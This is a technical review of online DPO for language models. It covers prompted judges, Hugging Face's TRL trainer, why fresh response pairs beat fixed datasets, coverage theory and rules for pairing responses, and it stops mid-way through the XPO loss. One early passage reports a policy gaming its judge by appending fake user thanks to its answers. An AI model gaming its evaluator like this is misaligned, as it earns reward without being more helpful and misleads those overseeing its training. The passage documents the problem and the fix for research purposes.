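Changing what counts as a good response requires only editing the instructions of a prompted judge, whereas a reward model must be retrained on new verdicts. Guo and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness task by training two more policies, changing only the judge's instructions. For one, they told the judge to always prefer the shorter response when two were of similar quality. For the other, they asked it to choose the response that was both more helpful and shorter.

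Under the original instructions, responses settled at about 120 tokens. The tie-breaking instruction shortened them to about 90, and the stronger one to about 40. Human ratings fell along with the length, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the policy with the shortest responses had lost most of the quality gained in training.

Changing the judge's instructions also fixed a problem in early experiments. The policy had learned to continue the conversation after its own answer, writing a reply in which the user thanks it for being so helpful, and the judge apparently rated such responses highly. The group added a sentence to the instructions saying that any response that tries to extend the conversation counts as unhelpful, or as harmful on the harmlessness task, and the policy stopped doing it. This is an early case of a policy learning to exploit its judge, and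 a person had to read the responses to notice it.

### The trainer in Hugging Face's TRL

People outside large laboratories can try online DPO through TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face. Its documentation page, *Online DPO Trainer*, credits the method to Guo and colleagues. The user supplies a model, a dataset of prompts without responses, and a way to judge responses. If the user gives no reference policy, the trainer makes one from the starting model. The default $\beta$ (0.1), sampling temperature (0.9) and learning rate match the paper's, and the user can choose either the DPO or the IPO loss. The trainer limits responses to 64 tokens by default, which is enough for a summary of a Reddit post but little else.

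In the version of early 2026, the user could choose either a pairwise judge or one or more reward functions, but not both. A reward function can be a reward model or any code that takes prompts and responses and returns numbers. If there are several, the trainer adds up their results. The end-token penalty from the worked step is a setting of this trainer. It worked only with reward functions, since a pairwise judge gives no score to subtract from. An early version of the documentation calls it the "EOS trick" (EOS stands for "end of sequence") and recommends it for more coherent responses.

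During training, the library logs the judge's average score, the score gap between chosen and rejected responses, the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the share of responses that contain an end token. It also logs the implicit rewards of both responses and how often those rewards rank the pair the same way the judge does. The documentation recommends watching the judge's score minus the KL penalty, which the method tries to maximize and which should keep rising. However, a rising score from the judge does not guarantee better responses.

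The documentation also describes a rising reward for both chosen and rejected responses as a sign that the model is improving, but this doesn't follow if it refers to the implicit rewards. Both responses come from the current policy, so the average of their log-ratios estimates the KL divergence from the reference, and the average implicit reward is roughly $\beta$ times that divergence. It rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference, whether the responses get better or worse.

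To check its implementation, Hugging Face trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on the Reddit summaries. The judge was a reward model of the same size as the policy. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. At 1 billion parameters, online DPO won 54.2% of comparisons and offline DPO 42.2%. At 2.8 billion the figures were 74.6% and 51.7%, and at 6.9 billion 79.6% and 70.1%. This was a software test, and the documentation gives few details of the offline runs, but it usefully complements the PaLM 2 results, in which online DPO did not beat offline DPO on this task when the judge was a prompted model of the policy's size. Here it did, using a reward model of that size trained for the task.

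Hugging Face has since given the trainer a lower status in the library. *TRL v1.0* (2026), the company's announcement of a major release in March, divides the trainers into a stable core, for which it promises not to break users' code, and an experimental part without that promise. The stable core includes offline DPO and GRPO, a policy-gradient method that, like online DPO, trains on fresh responses. Online DPO is in the experimental part, and Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation still listed it as experimental in mid-2026. The company decides which methods to promote by comparing how many people use them with the work of maintaining them, and it did not name online DPO as a candidate.

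According to the same announcement, the library's judge classes were a design mistake and hardly anyone used them. By version 1.3, Hugging Face had removed the judge option from the online DPO trainer, leaving only reward functions. To reproduce the original method, in which a language model compares two responses, users now have to write code that converts the model's choice into a number for each response.

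## Explaining why fresh pairs help, 2024 and 2025

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, online DPO had the advantages of both fresh responses and verdicts from a model much larger than the policy. A second group at Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), removed the advantage of better verdicts in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They found that training on fresh responses still worked better, and they tested five possible reasons. Other groups looked for a theoretical explanation by studying what a finite dataset leaves undetermined and what an update does when the policy has written both responses.

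### The same labelled pairs for both methods

Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human judgments and used this "golden" model in place of human raters. They used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data, and paired answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh responses from the policy. This smaller model and the policy each had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the IPO loss, and the group expects the results to carry over to DPO, which behaves similarly.

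The judge was therefore trained only on preference pairs that the offline policy was also trained on, so it would have been reasonable to expect online and offline training to perform equally well.

The group scored a policy by how often the golden model preferred its responses to those of a fixed, strong policy. For both methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model grew. At equal KL divergence the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets, with larger margins on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the group tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for the offline method but only a single setting for the online one. They did not try to equalize compute, and online training uses more.

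### Testing five explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training beats offline training only because its responses are far more varied than those in a fixed dataset. They saved every pair from an online run, together with the judge's verdicts, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, though it came close to the online result on Chatbot Arena. A response seems to be most useful around the time when the policy would write it. The timing need not be exact, since light shuffling did no harm and only heavier shuffling lowered the win rate. Semi-online DPO later relied on this tolerance.

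To test whether poor responses in the fixed datasets were the problem, the group used the final online policy, whose responses were much better than the SFT model's, to generate both sides of every pair, and the golden model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. This contradicts the theory of offline IPO, which predicts that the trained policy will improve on whichever policy generated the data. The prediction assumes that the data can contain any possible response, but a well-trained policy generates only a narrow range of them.

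Another dataset paired responses from the SFT model with responses from an online policy after 800 updates, and it worked well. A further dataset paired the 800-update policy with the 4,000-update one and did not work well, even though it also contrasted an earlier policy with a later one. Pairs helped when they included at least one response that the policy was likely to write at the start of its own training.

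Policies that ranked responses better did not write better ones, which counts against ranking ability as another explanation for the performance gap between online and offline policies. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also serve as a classifier, since the log-ratio gap $h$ shows which of two responses it ranks higher. The separate judge was a better classifier, with about 70 to 90% accuracy on its training data against a peak of about 70% for an offline policy. But on the original pairs, offline policies reached 60 to 70% accuracy while online policies stayed just below 50%, and the online policies still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. No policy of either kind ranked pairs of its own responses clearly better than chance.

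In the same runs, the offline policies achieved their accuracy by lowering the probability of the dataset's rejected responses more than that of the chosen ones. The probability of the chosen responses also fell, and much more than in online training. A policy that rarely writes either response has learned little about what to write instead.

The group also tested whether the problem was contrasting two responses. They replaced IPO with a loss that ignores the rejected response and raises the probability of the chosen one, which is in effect supervised training on the better of the two. Online training still beat offline training on two of three datasets, with Chatbot Arena again the exception, but the shuffled pairs now did about as well as the online run. A plausible reason is that supervised training never pushes down a response, whereas a contrastive loss can push down text that the policy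 no longer writes and shift the probability to any other text.

Finally, larger policies might not need fresh responses. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result as the policy grew. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also shrank, but slowly, and the experiment can't show whether it would close at larger sizes. The models are all small by 2026 standards, and Tang and colleagues list the lack of state-of-the-art models as a limitation.

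A month earlier, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) had reached a compatible conclusion in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They found that sampling from the policy and using a contrastive loss bring separate benefits, and they recommend combining the two. They also found that online training brings no clear gain when the responses that the reward model scores highest already lie within the range of the offline data. The value of fresh pairs would then depend on how far the policy has to move from its starting data.

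### What a fixed dataset has to cover

Offline DPO constrains a policy only on the responses in its dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that many policies can therefore minimize the same loss. Starting from any minimizer, scaling down the probabilities of all the responses in the dataset by a common factor and distributing the freed probability in any way among responses outside it leaves the loss unchanged, because the factor cancels in every comparison.

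Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this danger in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They constructed a case in which the DPO policy picks a response that is outside the data and has zero probability under the RLHF policy. They argued that the policies RLHF can produce are a subset, often the desirable one, of those that minimize the DPO loss. However, their construction lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong, so one could object that a well-trained policy would not behave this way.

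In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) answer this objection with an example in which the implicit reward is nearly perfect on the data. There are three possible responses, but the reference policy writes only the first two, so the data contain only those. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0, that $\beta=0.1$, and that the first response has a reward 0.11 higher than the second. The best policy then writes the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%.

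Now suppose that DPO learns both rewards 0.01 too low. Each probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.01/0.1}\approx0.905$, to 67.9% and 22.6%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The policy still ranks the first two responses correctly, and by the right margin. But the reference policy gives the third response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective from which DPO derives its loss is minus infinity.

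Real language models give no text a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy wrote the third response one time in a trillion, the KL penalty would be finite, at about 0.24, but still more than twice the reward gap. The offline DPO loss does not reflect this penalty. A method that measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses would sample the third response about once in ten draws and start lowering its probability.

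Song and colleagues turn this contrast into two theorems about coverage, the degree to which a dataset includes what a policy might write. They assume that the reference policy wrote the data. Offline DPO needs what they call global coverage, a constant $C$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A policy could put all its probability on a single text, so this condition requires the reference policy to give every text a probability of at least $1/C$. If it does, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data. Without this condition, DPO has no guarantee. For text, $C$ is enormous. If the reference policy gives each of a response's 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability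 below $10^{-30}$, so $C$ must exceed $10^{30}$.

For online reinforcement learning, the same inequality has to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy, because training cannot move the policy further than that. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$, or 20 for scores between −1 and 1 with $\beta=0.1$. The guarantee has the same form as DPO's, with a constant that is never larger and may be much smaller.

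Song and colleagues point out that the smaller constant can still be very large, because the probability ratio on one response can be huge even when the KL divergence is modest. In their theorems, "online" refers to methods like PPO, with a reward model trained on the fixed pairs. They leave methods that collect new verdicts, such as that of Guo and colleagues, to future work. The theorems don't conflict with the shuffling experiment, even though that experiment counted against "coverage". Tang and colleagues showed that adding the responses from one online run to the data does not help much, but no finite dataset comes near to global coverage, including the shuffled one.

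Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), a remedy suggested by the theory, runs offline DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses. Nobody judges these responses, so any benefit comes from sampling alone. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, offline DPO won 44.4% of GPT-4's comparisons with human-written summaries and HyPO won 50.5%, with a KL divergence of 49 instead of 69. With Llama 3 8B on general chat, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for longer answers, was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. The chat run also penalized length, so that gain cannot be credited to the KL penalty alone, and training took 18 hours instead of 3. HyPO's summaries still did worse than published PPO results in a similar setting. Measuring the KL divergence on fresh responses thus accounts for part of the online advantage, at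 least on summaries.

When DPO moves probability away from the responses in its dataset, some of it can go to good responses, because a model that has learned what good responses have in common can apply this to new ones. Song and colleagues illustrated this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features, and preference pairs drawn from only 50 of them, which did not include the best response. DPO lowered the average probability of the preferred responses it trained on and raised that of the best response. In a second simulation, they removed the features so that the model could not apply what it learned about one response to another. DPO then raised the average probability of the unseen responses without any information about which of them were good. Language models are closer to the first case, which may be why offline DPO works as well as it does. But the policy is still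 extrapolating, and training without fresh responses includes no check on the result.

### What the first update does

The DPO gradient gives a more direct account of what changes when the policy writes both responses. Consider one prompt at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and every pair has weight one half. Write $g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Apart from the learning rate, the expected step is

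$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}\big]=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big].$$

Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two responses in the order the policy wrote them, and let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The bracket is $g(y_1)-g(y_2)$ with probability $p$ and the negative of that otherwise, so its average is $(2p-1)\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$.

Two facts simplify this. The responses are independent draws from the same policy, so swapping their names changes nothing and both halves of the expression contribute equally. And the average of $g(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero, because probabilities always add up to one and cannot all rise together. What remains is

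$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]=2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[P(y\succ\pi)\,g(y)\big],$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a fresh response from the policy. The right-hand side is $2\beta$ times the gradient of

$$W(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{frozen}}}\big[p(y\succ y')\big],$$

the trained policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. In expectation, the first online DPO update is therefore a policy-gradient step, the kind of step on which PPO also builds, with the chance of winning as the reward. The argument holds for any judge, including one whose preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

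Suppose the policy writes response A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the judge always prefers C to B and B to A. Counting a draw between identical responses as half a win, A beats a fresh response 25% of the time, B 65% and C 90%. If each response has its own adjustable score in the model, the gradient of the policy's win rate with respect to that score is the response's probability times the amount by which its own win rate exceeds one half. The gradient is −0.125 for A, +0.045 for B and +0.080 for C. B gains even though C is better, because B wins more than half the time against the policy's responses.

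If C's probability were 0.1% instead of 20%, it would win almost every comparison, but its push would be about 0.0005, or 1/160 as large. Online DPO learns slowly about good responses that the policy rarely writes, so later methods add exploration bonuses.

When the pairs come from another model, the average of $g(y)$ over the data is no longer zero, and the step is not the gradient of the policy's own win rate. The step pushes up responses that beat the rest of the dataset, in proportion to how often they occur there. An excellent response that the policy would almost never write can get a large push that hardly changes what the policy writes. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data worked best when at least one response in each pair was close to the SFT model.

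After the first update, the weights begin to differ from one half. As long as the implicit reward gaps are small, replacing the weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ by its linear approximation $\frac12-\frac{\beta h}{4}$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}\big]\approx 2\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(W(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{4}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

with the frozen copy now taken from the current policy. A KL penalty on the policy's own responses has appeared although no one added it to the loss. It is the same kind of penalty that HyPO brings in separately, and it comes out of the DPO loss only when the policy has written both responses. The approximation breaks down once the policy separates its responses by wide margins.

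Kim and colleagues derive a matching condition for pairs from any source. A gradient step raises the probability of a response if its true chance of beating the responses it is compared with in the data exceeds the chance implied by the policy's implicit reward. At the reference policy, that implied chance is one half, as in the example above. The change is also larger when the response appears more often in the pairs. Their main argument for sampling quality is that good responses get a stronger signal in their favor when they appear more often, and an improving policy produces them more often. Within a simplified model of alignment, they prove that a standard online DPO loop converges. Their loop fully minimizes the loss on each batch of data before generating the next and then resets the reference policy, which is usually called iterative DPO.

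Their formula treats each response separately, but in a real model, an update on one response can also change the probability of others. In one of their experiments, a single update on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted, but it also made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely. With many pairs at once, these side effects added up, and many chosen responses became less likely.

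### Online IPO and the preference game

For the IPO loss, the same calculation needs no approximation. The loss is quadratic in $h$, and the expected step on fresh pairs is exactly

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{IPO}}\big]=\frac{4}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(W(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Training thus improves the policy against its current self, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the new policy then becomes the opponent. In the 2024 paper *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello and colleagues show that optimizing the IPO loss on fresh pairs amounts to finding the Nash equilibrium of a game through this kind of self-play. The paper also links IPO to Nash mirror descent.

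The game has two players, who each choose a policy. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the judge picks a winner. A player's payoff is the probability of winning minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference policy, with the opponent's penalty added back so that one side's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Both then play the same policy $\pi^*$, which satisfies

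$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}P(y\succ\pi^*)\Big).$$

Offline IPO has the same formula, except that the opponent on the right is the fixed policy that generated the dataset instead of $\pi^*$.

The difference matters most when preferences run in a circle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. In the equilibrium each response keeps its probability of one third, because no response beats the mixture. But if 60% of the responses in a dataset are B and 20% each are A and C, then A wins 70% of the time against the dataset, B 50% and C 30%. A looks best only because the dataset contains so much B. With $\beta=0.1$ the offline optimum produces A 87% of the time, and a policy that always answered with C would beat it in most comparisons.

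If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are no such circles. The best policy is then both a fixed point of online DPO and the optimum of offline DPO on data with full coverage. Fresh pairs don't change this target, but they help training reach it with a limited number of pairs.

### The claim that online DPO is supervised training

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. According to its abstract, online DPO "effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses". If so, judging fresh pairs would take more work than simply imitating good examples, for much the same result.

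The claim rests on three assumptions. The chosen responses come from a fixed outside source, such as human writers or a stronger model. The current policy writes only the rejected responses, independently of the chosen ones. And $\beta$ is small enough for every pair to have a weight of about one half. As noted above, $g(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so the rejected responses contribute nothing in expectation. This leaves $\frac{\beta}{2}\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]$, which is a supervised step on the chosen responses. The next term in the expansion is again a KL penalty. SPIN uses this arrangement, except that its reference policy changes, and Pan and colleagues' result helps explain why it cannot go beyond its dataset.

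This result doesn't conflict with the win-rate derivation, because the two concern different data. In online DPO as Guo and colleagues defined it, the policy writes both responses and the judge decides which is chosen. The first step still resembles supervised training. The two responses together are ordinary samples from the policy, so the average of $g(y_w)$ is exactly the negative of the average of $g(y_l)$, and the expected step equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]$. But the chosen responses come from the latest policy, so they improve as it does, and the limit is what the judge can recognize rather than the quality of a fixed set of chosen responses.

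The small-$\beta$ assumption can also fail at commonly used values, which Pan and colleagues put between 0.03 and 0.1. The weight depends on $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap, so a wide gap moves it far from one half even when $\beta$ is small. Wide gaps arise easily when one response comes from a different model.

Pan and colleagues tested their prediction on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, an openly released model. For each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they gathered five responses from various models and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares three ways of using the best of the five. The last row shows ordinary offline DPO from another of their experiments.

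| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best response against the current policy's | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best response against the worst of the five | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts, though DPO is slightly ahead on all five tests. The last row is more surprising. Offline DPO with a fixed, poor rejected response did better on four of the five tests than the half-online version, in which the policy writes only the rejected response. One of those four was IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

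The paper argues more broadly that the quality of the chosen response matters most. With the rejected response fixed at the worst tier, raising the chosen one from low to best lifted the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response as the chosen one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected response varied. Mixing in some fresh responses also helped. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs that used the policy's own responses as the rejected ones raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further improvement.

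These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, whose offline policies gained almost nothing from a dataset of excellent responses. Part of the reason may be that both responses in each of those pairs came from the same strong policy, so they differed little. But pairs between the 800-update and 4,000-update policies also failed, so the policies being trained may matter too. An 8-billion-parameter model with extensive fine-tuning can probably write many of the good responses already, whereas a 770-million-parameter one may not have been able to. Neither group trained both kinds of policy on the same data, which would settle the question.

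### How much the choice of method matters

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the choice of preference data affected scores more than the switch from offline DPO to PPO. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an earlier model in the same series, varied one part of the training at a time, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8. After offline DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. Switching to PPO with the same preference data added an average of 0.7 points over five datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, including by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of them.

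The changes in individual categories were larger than the average change. PPO gained 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and lost 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to reason step by step on maths problems, which may explain the reasoning gain. It is uncertain how much of this comes from fresh responses, since PPO also has a different update rule and a separate reward model. An online DPO run on the same data would have helped separate these effects.

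Ivison and colleagues partly disagree with Pan and colleagues about data quality. They found that the quality of the verdicts mattered more than the quality of the responses. Datasets in which annotators scored helpfulness, honesty and similar aspects separately did better than those with one overall judgment, and this seemed to matter more than which models wrote the responses. A better judge might help online DPO a lot, since it gets a new verdict on every pair, but in their PPO runs a larger reward model gave a large gain only in math. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with the same UltraFeedback training data, raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58% but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

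## Choosing which responses to compare, 2024 to 2026

A better judge can improve the labels in online DPO, and so can pairs that are easier to tell apart. In the basic loop, the policy writes two responses and the trainer uses both, however similar they are. The two often differ in little more than wording, and the judge's verdict on such a pair is close to random. The policy learns little even from a correct verdict, because the update raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of the other, and these changes mostly cancel when the texts are nearly identical.

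If the true quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, and the judge's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same spread, the judge picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time and mislabels the other 25% of pairs. That accuracy is a little above the 70% agreement with people that Guo and colleagues measured for their judges.

### Pairing the best with the worst

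The usual remedy is to sample $K$ responses, score them all, and use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. Iterative DPO and self-rewarding training both did this with four responses per prompt. In the model above, this makes the label right 89% of the time with four samples and 96% with eight.

A judge might score four responses 7.4, 6.9, 6.8 and 5.2. If the gap between two scores predicts human verdicts through the Bradley–Terry formula, people would agree with the judge on which response is better 90% of the time for the pair scored 7.4 and 5.2, but only 52% of the time for the pair scored 6.9 and 6.8. The average over all six possible pairs would be 73%.

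Training on only the best and worst responses gives a cleaner label, but the middle responses never enter the loss, even though the policy wrote them and the judge scored them. The one that scored 6.9 may be nearly as good as the best. Eight samples could also have made four random pairs instead of one pair with a wide score gap. The extra scoring takes little compute with a reward model, but a judge that only compares two responses at a time needs up to ten comparisons to find the best and worst of eight.

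When a check only marks responses right or wrong, the best and worst are any correct and any incorrect response, and sampling more responses helps by avoiding ties. If the policy solves a problem nine times in ten, two attempts include both a correct and an incorrect response 18% of the time, and eight attempts do so 57% of the time.

The rule also changes what the policy learns. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's own responses that $y$ outscores, and assume there are no ties. A given response is the best of $K$ with probability $F(y)^{K-1}$ and the worst with probability $(1-F(y))^{K-1}$. In the notation of the earlier derivation, the expected first step becomes

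$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]=\frac{\beta K}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(F(y)^{K-1}-(1-F(y))^{K-1}\big)\,g(y)\Big].$$

For $K=2$ this is the win-rate gradient again, but for $K=8$ more of the weight goes to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A response that outscores 95% of the others gets a push of $2.8\beta$ instead of $0.9\beta$, while one that outscores 60% gets $0.1\beta$ instead of $0.2\beta$. This helps if the top scores are accurate. But in the model above, half of the best response's lead over the average is judge error, and the update reinforces that half too.

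### The gap within a pair

Pairing the best response with the worst widens the quality gap between them without making either better than what the policy can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a policy, even when both are weaker than its own.

Their clearest test measures quality by the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels gave 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings gave 6.1. The model had learned from the pairs to add headings,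 and nothing in the fixed dataset limited how many. In online DPO, the judge would at least have seen the responses with 81 headings.

A more realistic test was closer to online DPO because the policy itself wrote the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts before training, then paired its answers with rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO was small, but none of the chosen responses was better than what the policy could already write.

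To find out how wide the quality gap between paired responses should be, the group built 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, always marking the larger model's response as preferred, and trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B on each. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which came from far stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

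Training on two datasets made the policy worse. Both datasets paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training, and the group suspects that the policy was learning to avoid good text. Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure with pairs in which both responses came from the same strong policy.

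Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most. This seems to contradict the hypothesis, but when they improved the chosen response against a fixed poor one, they also widened the gap between the two. When they varied the rejected response against the best one, the score hardly changed, as one would expect if most of those gaps were already on the plateau. Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses far below the policy's level help less. Online DPO avoids that problem because the policy generates the chosen responses itself, so they are at its level.

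In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compare pairing rules directly. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models, used a rule to select two, and had a large language model score those two. They then trained the same Tülu model on each rule's pairs with offline DPO. Several rules use a small ensemble of reward models that is updated as labels arrive. The average of the ensemble's scores estimates a response's quality, and the spread of the scores shows how uncertain that estimate is.

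| Pairing rule | Responses judged per prompt | Mean gain on four benchmarks, in points | Gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 28.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, unjudged | 0 | 13.7 | 31.6 | 5.5 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
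| Two responses likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 2 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 5.5 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 28.1 | 4.0 |

The rules that look for a wide gap did much better than random pairs. The rules from bandit theory, which pick uncertain comparisons or two strong candidates, did worse. They are good at finding the best response, but that tends to produce pairs whose two responses are similar in quality. With the two rules that predict the gap, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

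Much of the advantage of best-against-worst pairs is in AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. On GSM8K they gained no more than random pairs, and on IFEval they lost 1.6 points. The loss function also matters. When the dataset was large, random pairs did far better with IPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The results may also overstate what an online trainer can expect, because thirty models of very different strength produce responses with much wider gaps in quality than eight samples from one policy.

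There is also a theoretical reason to pair high-reward responses with low-reward ones. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) study how fast DPO converges when each response has its own adjustable score and the gradient is exact. If pairs are drawn uniformly, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as in 0.1, 0.05, 0.025. Their proposed sampler makes each error roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, as in 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001.

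The reason lies in the slope of the sigmoid. DPO corrects a small error in the implicit reward gap of a pair at a rate proportional to $\sigma'(d)$, where $d$ is the gap. This slope is 0.25 at $d=0$ and 0.018 at $d=4$, so errors on wide pairs take about 14 times as long to correct. Sampling each pair in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(d)}=2+e^{d}+e^{-d}$$

cancels the slope, and a single step of the right size then removes nearly all the error on every pair. The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The exponential terms correspond to drawing one response from a distribution that favors high rewards and the other from one that favors low rewards. No one can sample texts uniformly or follow an exact gradient in a language model, so practical versions have to approximate this scheme by mixing the outputs of the policy and the reference policy.

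### When the policy never writes the better response

Pairing rules only choose among responses already generated. If the policy writes an excellent response one time in a million, two or even eight samples are unlikely to include it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call sampling from the policy alone passive exploration and prove that it can fail. In their example, there are two possible responses and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. For up to $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, there is a fixed chance that every policy online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is about 134,000 rounds with $\beta=0.01$ but only six with $\beta=0.05$, so the result matters mainly when regularization is weak.

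Their method, XPO, takes one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. A judge labels the pair, and the trainer minimizes a loss over all pairs collected so far:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

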